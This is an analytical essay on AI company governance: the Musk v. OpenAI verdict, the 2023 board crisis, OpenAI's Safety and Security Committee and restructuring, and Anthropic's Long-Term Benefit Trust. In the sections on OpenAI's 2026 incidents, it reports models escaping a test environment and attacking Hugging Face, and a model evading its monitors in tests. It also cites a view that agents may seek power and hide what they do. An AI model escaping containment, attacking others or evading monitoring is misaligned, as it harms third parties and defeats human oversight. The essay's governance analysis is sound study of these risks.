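Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted Altman removed from the leadership.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable trust.

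Musk sued in 2024. According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The cut-off dates for his claims therefore fell in 2021 and 2022, and the jury found that any harm to him had happened before those dates. Both dates are earlier than Altman's dismissal in November 2023.

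Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That summer, IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported on a separate appeal, which xAI brought over alleged theft of trade secrets.

The jury reached its verdict without having to decide whether Altman misled his directors or whether they were right to dismiss him in November 2023. The testimony is still valuable because witnesses risked a perjury charge and faced questions from both sides, but no court has ruled on which of them to believe. Several witnesses also had interests of their own. Sutskever thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, and Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab.

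### Would a better-prepared board have won?

Many people take the crisis as proof that a board's legal control fails when investors and staff oppose it. The directors had all the formal power they needed, and WilmerHale accepted that the dismissal was within their discretion. Employees and one investor still made it unworkable in a few days, without a court ruling. Zilis recalled Nadella describing Microsoft's position towards OpenAI as "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. The description was largely accurate, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for both money and computing power.

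Another explanation is that the directors handled a defensible decision badly. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Nearly all of his screenshots came from Murati. He repeated claims about Altman's and Brockman's earlier jobs without checking them and never spoke to several people his memo named as witnesses. As far as he knew, nobody else on the board did either. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

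The board explained itself no better to outsiders. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour and called the dismissal "amateur city". Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and said they had not followed a process that people could trust. In their letter, staff also criticised "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and the choice of a second interim chief executive within two days.

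Murati's role is the best evidence that preparation mattered. She had supplied much of the case against Altman, and if she had said so publicly, staff would have had a reason to take the board seriously. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to legitimise the decision and did not see that she was the person who could do it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors could have asked her beforehand whether she would defend the decision in front of the company, and waited if she refused.

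The board kept its discussions secret because Sutskever expected Altman to stop them if he found out. Once Altman did know, he won the backing of Microsoft and most of the staff within three days. A slow and open inquiry would have given him longer to organise. So some of what looks like bad preparation was a response to the chief executive's actual power.

As a middle course between secrecy and a full public inquiry, the directors could have first hired a law firm to investigate and put Altman on leave while it worked. Staff might still have protested, but there would have been less to protest about, and the board could have published findings instead of one vague sentence. The investigation came only after Altman's return.

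The two explanations differ over what would have happened if the board had presented checked evidence and had Murati's support. If staff were mainly protecting the share sale, they would have revolted anyway, but if they were mainly angry at an unexplained decision, many would have waited. The letter's wording suggests anger, but employees worried about money would also have had good reason to write about process. Comparing how many employees with large and small shareholdings signed would not easily settle the question, because nearly everyone did.

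The crisis shows that full legal control of a company does not guarantee that a board's decision will last. A single case can't show how often boards with such control lose, or that a careful one would have lost. OpenAI was also unusual in 2023 because its chief executive was exceptionally popular with the staff, and its main investor could offer all of them jobs and computing power within a weekend.

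The case is even weaker evidence of what happens when a board blocks a dangerous product. Directors who stop a release can point to test results, and the chief executive keeps his job, so employees have less reason to take sides. A delay would still cost employees money if a share sale were about to happen. OpenAI's directors never tried to block a release, partly because they often didn't know what the company was about to release.

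## OpenAI's board and safety committee since 2023

The board that took over OpenAI after the crisis of November 2023 had no safety-minded directors. OpenAI has since set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can stop a model's release, and has promised two states that it will keep the committee. The SSC has delayed some models, but its part in OpenAI's largest safety decisions of 2026 is unclear.

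### From advisory group to independent committee

The board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman had dismantled OpenAI's safety team only weeks earlier, and that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had just left.

At first the committee could only make recommendations. OpenAI gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes and report to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors were Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five of OpenAI's technical leaders were also members, including its heads of safety systems and security. Several members were therefore reviewing work they managed, and Altman could vote on the committee's advice again when it reached the board.

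Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who studies the robustness of AI models, joined that summer. OpenAI's announcement of Kolter's appointment shows that Altman was still a member at the time.

Altman left the committee that September, at the end of its 90-day review (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Under OpenAI's new rules, quoted by Peters of The Verge, managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". That phrase left it unclear whether the four directors could delay a model if the rest of the board disagreed. The board set out the details in a resolution it signed on 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had still not published two years later.

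### The plan to convert

Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, which valued the company at $157 billion, could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not convert to a for-profit company within two years. Such a term does not add anyone to the board, but it puts pressure on the directors to complete the conversion on time, because OpenAI might otherwise have to repay a large sum.

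In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business and the nonprofit fund charitable work in health care, education and science. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, compares this plan with the final one. The group's members include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy organisations. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder, so the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would have been a committee of a charity that no longer controlled an AI developer.

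The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, objected. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, the month of the funding round. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after she and Bonta pressed it to. OpenAI announced the new plan in May 2025. Later that month, responding to a petition that asked Bonta to intervene, it wrote to him that many of its opponents' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts" (OpenAI, 2025).

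The states' pressure may not be the whole explanation. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Elon Musk. Such rights protect managers from hostile shareholders as well as the mission. But the bid doesn't easily explain the detailed safety terms, which do nothing to keep a buyer out.

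Investors still got most of what they wanted. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, and all its investors now own ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

### Who can appoint and remove the company's directors

OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a statement with nearly identical terms the next day. Both states agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for about twenty commitments.

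The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. As long as it holds these shares, its board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum doesn't describe that power as sole. Not For Private Gain attributes this to the PBC's charter, which also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three directors on a board of nine.

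They would find this hard to do against the Foundation's wishes. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes against a removal, the share of the remaining votes needed is:

66.7 / 74 ≈ 90%

Microsoft could block any attempt to remove a director by declining to join it. The threshold for removal falls as OpenAI issues new shares, and would be about 78% if the Foundation's stake shrank to 15%. Only the Foundation appoints directors, so the other shareholders could not choose a replacement, and a removal would mostly serve as a warning to the other directors.

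The PBC also needs the Foundation's written consent to amend the stated mission, sell the company, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. It needs the same consent for charter changes that would harm the Class N shares in particular, "including by way of merger or otherwise". The reference to mergers closes the gap that left preferred shareholders without a vote in *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft*.

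The Foundation's board can still give up the Class N shares. It would have to notify California before agreeing to a charter amendment that removed the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but it would not need the state's permission.

### What directors may consider

Directors usually balance shareholders' returns against other interests, but on safety and security questions the PBC's charter allows them to consider only the mission.

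A director who voted to launch an unsafe model because a funding round was about to close would be breaking the charter, but this would be hard to prove. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that this requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful competitors. The rule excludes money as a reason for launching, but it permits many other arguments for the same vote.

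The rule's scope also depends on what counts as a safety issue. It covers everything the SSC decides, but OpenAI hasn't explained how it separates safety issues from other issues. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission could easily conflict.

### The committee's powers under the agreement

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must remain a committee of the Foundation. It oversees safety practices in model development and deployment, and it can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release, even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Without that provision, managers could answer any objection by showing that the model met the company's standards.

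The OpenAI Foundation and the public benefit corporation also had to sign a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's safety-related actions. This seems to settle the doubt left by the 2024 wording about the full board. However, the contract isn't public, and the memorandum defines the right only as consistent with earlier practice.

The chair of the SSC can't be a director of the PBC, but may attend all meetings of its board and committees. Kolter, who was chair when the restructuring took effect, receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive and any further safety information they get. The memorandum does not list any grounds for excluding him from meetings, so his position is much stronger than that of a typical investor's observer. But his observer rights cover only what managers share with the board, so he has no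 right as an observer to see a worrying test result that they keep from the directors.

None of these terms protects Kolter personally. The Foundation's board could choose a different chair or change the committee's members, and the memorandum requires advance notice only of material changes to the committee's authority.

### Notice, duration and enforcement

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction of its Class N rights or a move out of the state. Bonta's office can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet with the office twice a year, and senior PBC managers must be available every quarter.

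Three weeks is enough time for an attorney general to prepare a lawsuit, but the memorandum gives the state no veto. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum sets no penalties for a breach. It has no end date and stays in force if OpenAI lists its shares. It can end only if both parties agree in writing, so a later attorney general could agree to release OpenAI from it.

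Enforcement depends on whoever holds the office, as it does for charities generally. The memorandum makes enforcement easier because the state can point to specific promises, such as a yearly public report on the mission, instead of proving that directors neglected a broad charitable purpose.

### Who sits on the two boards

The Foundation had eight directors in June 2026 and then added three. In July it appointed two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted their appointment as preparation for a stock market listing, which OpenAI was considering for as early as 2027. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September.

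| Foundation director | Background | Also on the PBC's board | On the SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | Software executive | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of Quora | Yes | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician and former foundation head | Yes | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general | Yes | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes | No |
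| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former media executive | Yes | Yes |
| David Vélez | Head of Nubank | Yes | No |
| Robin Vince | Head of BNY | Yes | No |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist | No, observer | Yes, chair |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | No, observer | Yes |

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the restructuring, objects that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are not on the PBC's board. The count is correct. Seven of the eight directors on OpenAI's list sit on both boards, and Kolter sits only on the Foundation's. Vélez and Vince have since joined both boards, and Christiano has joined only the Foundation's.

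The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors. A majority of the Foundation's board is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four colleagues who are also company directors. The overlap extends to the SSC, where three of the five members also sit on the company's board if the 2024 members are all still there.

OpenAI arranged the overlap deliberately, "to avoid fragmented governance", and it has advantages. Both organisations have the same mission. The Foundation's directors also know the business because they run it, whereas the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that they knew too little about what OpenAI was doing. But a director with two roles has to remember which role applies to each decision. The memorandum addresses this with annual training on the two sets of duties, given partly by the PBC's own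 compliance chief.

Christiano is clearly a safety-minded director in the sense used here, and Kolter arguably is. That makes one or two of the eleven directors on the Foundation's board. Neither has a vote on the PBC's board.

Critics also question the independence of the other directors. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Vélez and Vince both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo owned shares in the chip maker Cerebras when it signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and that Taylor heads Sierra, a business partner. Holding shares in a supplier gives a director a reason to want OpenAI to keep growing quickly, though not a direct reason to approve an unsafe model.

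### Christiano's appointment

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He was an adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI, and later a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both of OpenAI's boards, but the OpenAI Foundation's notice describes him as a Foundation director, a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

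He gave his reasons the same day. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He thinks AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, and progress could then become extremely fast. Developers also train their AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

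He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. This partly answers the worry Ben Hoffman raised about Open Philanthropy's seat in 2017, though readers may still take his joining as an endorsement. He asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is hard to do for the SSC because it publishes so little about its decisions.

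Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. According to the Foundation's notice, he will recuse himself in that job from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The notice does not describe any limit on what he may decide at OpenAI.

Christiano's appointment also addressed a deadline, since the Foundation needed a second director who was not on the PBC's board by late October 2026. California's memorandum asks for "at least one current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair (NFP is the nonprofit), and OpenAI had earlier described this as an existing director moving off the company's board. If "current" means someone already serving in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify. Delaware's summary requires only that two directors not be on the PBC's board, which his appointment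 satisfies, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that he meets the requirement. But it calls the timing closer to public relations than to planning, because OpenAI's worst safety incident had become public seven weeks earlier.

Christiano's access is less secure than Kolter's. The memorandum guarantees observer rights only to the chair of the SSC, so Christiano attends at OpenAI's discretion.

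### Has the committee used its power?

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back.

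Kolter's sworn testimony about actual decisions shows that the committee had delayed models. But he was describing his own committee's work, in a case where OpenAI benefited from showing that nonprofit control was real. The models, dates and lengths of the delays are not public. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays it asked for caused them little trouble.

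Kolter has also described a remit that is a lot of work for four or five part-time directors. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), he said the committee was "not just talking about existential concerns" and dealt with the whole range of safety and security issues in widely used AI systems. Fortune's examples were a system that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction and a chatbot that harms people's mental health.

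OpenAI's board and safety committee faced a harder test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment during internal tests of their hacking ability, and about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. It disclosed on 21 July that its models were behind the attack.

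The SSC's power to halt a release would not have helped, because no release was involved. But the SSC also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and could presumably have demanded stricter controls if it had known about the warning signs. Whether it knew is not public, and OpenAI has said only that the SSC will oversee the investigation. If the committee did not know, it failed the information test at a critical moment. If it did know, it is unclear why the tests continued.

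The next decision was about GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking capability, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes delays to parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest training run until 28 August. The post attributes all of these decisions to OpenAI and does not mention the SSC. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release two days later, does not mention the SSC either.

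OpenAI reported that Astra respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor, but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. In tests where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were good enough under its own framework. The SSC, which exists to consider such questions, could still have insisted on more, but no outside body could have blocked the release in advance. The Next Web (2026) noted that the US government's review was voluntary and that the European Commission's powers apply only after a model is on the market.

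The committee may have approved Astra after a thorough review, or asked for some of the summer's delays. OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence against either possibility, because launch posts are mostly written for customers. But the delays are not evidence that the committee has influence, because managers had just learned that their models had attacked another company and had plenty of reasons to slow down without being told to.

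It is also unclear whether Christiano influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cancelled its release after finding safety problems in testing and stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Christiano had joined the SSC only weeks before, but the test results alone could explain the decision. Under the general procedure in OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, managers may review such decisions with the Safety Advisory Group, a group of staff who assess risks, and the SSC has oversight. The post does not establish who first proposed holding the model back.

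Outsiders would learn the most from a case where managers wanted to launch and the committee made them wait. Kolter's two formal requests may have been such cases. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is important because it shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons, but it is not known to have involved any disagreement.

### Where the committee gets its information

A strict committee needs its own sources of information, as Adams and Ferreira's model suggests, and the memorandum gives the Foundation a way to get them. The PBC must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides.

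Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had used this right to hire anyone to help the SSC, although it had recruited people to make grants. A committee without its own staff has to rely on the people whose work it is checking. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may be weak evidence of how he sees the SSC.

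Employees could fill some of the gap by approaching the committee directly. Three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, did so after OpenAI dismissed them. They addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC and two other groups because these groups were responsible for overseeing safety. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. This is one side of an employment dispute, and the three had reason to feel wronged. But if they are right about the effect on colleagues, the SSC will hear less from the staff most likely to notice a problem early.

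David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's launches, resigned that autumn with a different complaint. He thought OpenAI moved from launch to launch too fast to be careful, and that new rules alone would not fix this. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a committee that reviews each model near the end of its development acts too late to change much.

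### The case for the arrangement and the case against it

OpenAI describes its structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The Foundation chooses every director of the company and owned shares worth about $130 billion when the company restructured. It will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, so OpenAI argues that commercial success and the mission now advance together.

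Jennings makes a more modest case. She told the public that the original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, and that long negotiations had produced a structure requiring "primacy for safety and security". She is plainly right that the new structure is better than the original plan. Even Not For Private Gain, which argues that the restructuring harmed OpenAI's charitable mission, calls the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan.

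Before 2025, however, the nonprofit controlled the management of the whole business, whereas it now controls only safety decisions and the choice of directors. The critics also see the Foundation's shares as a problem. The Foundation gets a bonus if the share price rises tenfold, which rewards fast growth, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The PBC's charter requires the committee's members to ignore shareholders' financial interests, but the Foundation is a shareholder and could do a great deal of good with the money.

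Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that important questions about the safeguards were unanswered from the start, and that OpenAI did not reply when asked how it would keep the Foundation independent. A year later, critics disagreed about how well OpenAI had kept its promises. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed each commitment and judged most of them met or presumably met, including the SSC's power to halt releases. It listed the mission-only rule on safety as potentially broken because of the Hugging Face incident, and the promise of resources as potentially broken because the SSC seemed to have no staff. The incident shows that OpenAI's precautions failed, but not that directors put money ahead of the mission, which is what the rule forbids.

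The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, finding that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It accuses OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams in about two years and of removing safety from its mission, whereas Not For Private Gain found the mission unchanged since the restructuring. They may be referring to different documents, since the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and the report card refers to the wording of a mission statement.

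A stock market listing would test the arrangement again. The Class N shares should survive a listing because they are in the PBC's charter, and the Foundation would have to approve any change that weakened them. The SSC's approval right is less certain to survive because it is in an unpublished contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it will. California should have a copy of the contract, because the memorandum requires OpenAI to provide it and any material amendments. The state must also receive notice before the committee's authority changes.

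## Anthropic's Trust, from its founding to the stock market

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic gave a similar power over its board to outsiders, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who own none of the company's shares. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the trustees had the right to elect four of its seven directors. One of those four now also needs the approval of a committee that the founders will probably control.

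### A shareholder with no stake in profits

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which Anthropic's first investment documents provided for in 2021. The committee was due to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for members and reworked the legal structure, and in 2023 it replaced the committee with the Trust.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could let its directors weigh the public interest, but the directors were accountable only to shareholders, who alone could elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic thought AI might greatly harm or benefit people who have no contract with the company and so no way to bargain with it. To close this gap, it created the Trust, a shareholder whose task is to look after those people's interests alongside those of investors.

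The Trust is a purpose trust, which trustees run for a stated aim instead of for named beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as the public purpose in Anthropic's charter. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their successors for one-year terms. Before each election, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to Morley and colleagues, who helped design the Trust as the company's outside lawyers.

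The trustees hold Class T shares, which have almost no economic value but let them elect and remove certain directors. At first they could elect one of the five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and the Trust would be able to elect a majority within four years. Investors in the 2023 and later funding rounds got a seat of their own. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more as its effects on the world grow.

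The charter entitles the trustees to advance notice of some major decisions. A separate agreement lets them request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse a request if, for example, it needs to protect customers' confidential data or the cost would be clearly out of proportion to the benefit. These two grounds are narrower than those in NVCA's model observer clause, which would let a company withhold almost any sensitive test result.

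Anthropic wanted the trustees to act in extreme cases and did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business. For example, they would make sure that managers have an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. If the trustees neglect this work, the company can sue to enforce the Trust's purpose, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. But the trustees are supposed to keep these same parties in check. The designers do not mention any similar right for the public.

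### The override

Changes to the Trust's rights normally need the agreement of both the trustees and the shareholders. Before the Trust could elect a majority of the board, the board's agreement could take the place of the shareholders'. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can make changes without the trustees. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and explained that people rarely get a new kind of institution right the first time. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained seats, because there would then be more experience to draw on and more at stake.

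An early outside critic objected that the shareholders' override could leave the Trust without meaningful power. Even if shareholders never used it, trustees might avoid provoking them for fear that they would. Anthropic's announcement did not give the percentages required for an override, so readers could not tell whether a few large investors would be enough or nearly all shareholders would have to agree. The critic suspected that Anthropic would have published the terms if they had protected the Trust well.

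The suspicion is the weakest part of the objection, since companies keep investment terms private for many reasons. The point about fear is stronger, and it holds whatever the exact number is, unless that number is too high to realistically reach.

In May 2024, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that Amazon and Google, the company's largest commercial partners, held no voting shares, so they could not elect directors and would not count towards the supermajority in any vote on the Trust. Shares from an earlier round, many of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought, also carried no votes. These exclusions meant that fewer people had to agree, and the founders and early employees were probably a large part of that group.

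Others have seen the override as a strength. An academic paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, mainly because an investor supermajority can end the arrangement, a power Fortune called a "kill switch". Whether people want such a switch depends on whether they worry more about unaccountable trustees or impatient shareholders misusing their power.

### How the Trust filled its seats

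The Trust was slow to use its election rights. Its second seat became available in July 2024 and its third that November, according to the schedule TIME reported.

| Date | Change on the board | Appointed by | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, joins; Luke Muehlhauser leaves | The Trust | 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | The Trust | 5 |
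| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins | Not announced | 6 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joins | The Trust | 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | | 6 |

Under the 2021 plan, the first director was due in 2023, so Kreps joined at least five months late, although the redesign may have reset the timetable. Hastings joined ten months after the second seat became available. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority, 17 months after the date in TIME's schedule but within the four-year limit.

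It isn't clear how Anthropic counted that majority. A majority of the seven-member board is four, and Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan account for three. The fourth could be Liddell, although the notice of his appointment did not mention the Trust. Outside observers think it was more likely Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. They believe her seat passed to the Trust in November 2024 and the trustees left her in it. If they are right, one of the four directors who were supposed to make the board independent was a co-founder who helps run the company.

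Kreps left about five weeks after the announcement, which reduced the Trust's appointees to half of a board of six.

The delays don't show that investors or managers held the Trust back, since good candidates may have been hard to find and the Trust was itself short of members for much of this period. But the Trust's right to elect directors doesn't change the board until the Trust uses it, and from late 2024 to early 2026 Anthropic's board had fewer independent members than the schedule allowed.

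It is also debatable whether the new directors are safety-minded in the sense used here. All of them came from business or government, and none was known mainly for work on AI risk. They could still qualify if the trustees chose them because they would put safety first, but the trustees have said little publicly about how they choose.

### From AI safety to security and economics?

The people who choose the directors have changed almost completely since 2023.

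| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | By August 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | By August 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 |
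| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist, former dean of science at Harvard | October 2026 | |

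Critics say that expertise in policy, security and finance has replaced AI safety expertise among the trustees, and the table partly supports them. Christiano was the only technical AI safety researcher among the first five trustees, and Matheny was the other member with a strong interest in risks from AI. Both had left by April 2024, Matheny to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work and Christiano to take a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. None of the four later trustees has a background like Christiano's.

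But the Trust had little technical expertise to lose. Three of the first five trustees came from charities, and Matheny already represented security. "Finance" is also a slightly misleading label for Bernanke. Anthropic (2026) emphasised his research on financial crises and his experience of steering the US economy through one, both relevant to a company that expects to disrupt labour markets.

Stubbs doesn't fit the critics' description. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology, and he has written about the difficulty of reproducing research that relies on AI, as UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* notes. He could probably question a technical test report competently, even if alignment is not his field.

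The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair. It matters because trustees choose directors, and people who don't know a field well tend to find it harder to judge who is good at it.

The succession formula from economic theory gives a rough idea of how fast this happened. Only one of the five founding trustees remained after about three years. If each had the same yearly chance q of leaving, then:

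(1 − q)^3 = 0.2, so q ≈ 42%

That is much higher than the 25% in the earlier illustration, and none of the four successors so far has been a specialist in AI safety. The sample is too small to predict much, but it suggests that one-year terms and part-time roles for people with other careers lead to high turnover, and that nothing in the Trust's design reserves a place for safety expertise.

### Pay and independence

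Cuéllar left the Trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic said the Trust would choose his successor by its usual process. His departure left three trustees instead of five, and Stubbs filled only one of the two vacancies.

Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares, so they don't gain when the share price rises. But a fee of that size gives a trustee some reason to want another one-year term, and Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can go on to a senior job at the company. There is no sign that either prospect influenced him, but a waiting period between leaving the Trust and joining Anthropic would have avoided the question.

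### What the trustees have done so far

Appointing directors is the only formal power the Trust has clearly used. It is not known to have removed a director. Trustees also often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, according to a person who spoke to Weinberg and Pau.

The trustees also have a role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing models and deciding which safeguards they need. An earlier version promised that the trustees would promptly receive safety test results, along with a quarterly report on how well staff were following the policy. On paper, this gives them better information than most outside directors get.

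The board decided on changes to the policy but had to consult the Trust. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, the trustees should therefore have had a chance to object but no veto. Their advice does not seem to be public. They may have supported the new version, argued against it and lost, or improved it before it was published. As with OpenAI's safety committee, outsiders can see the result but cannot tell who changed it.

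### How a founders' share entered the prospectus

Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It made the seventh draft public on 26 October, and the earlier drafts also became public that day, so outsiders can see how the plan for control of the company changed.

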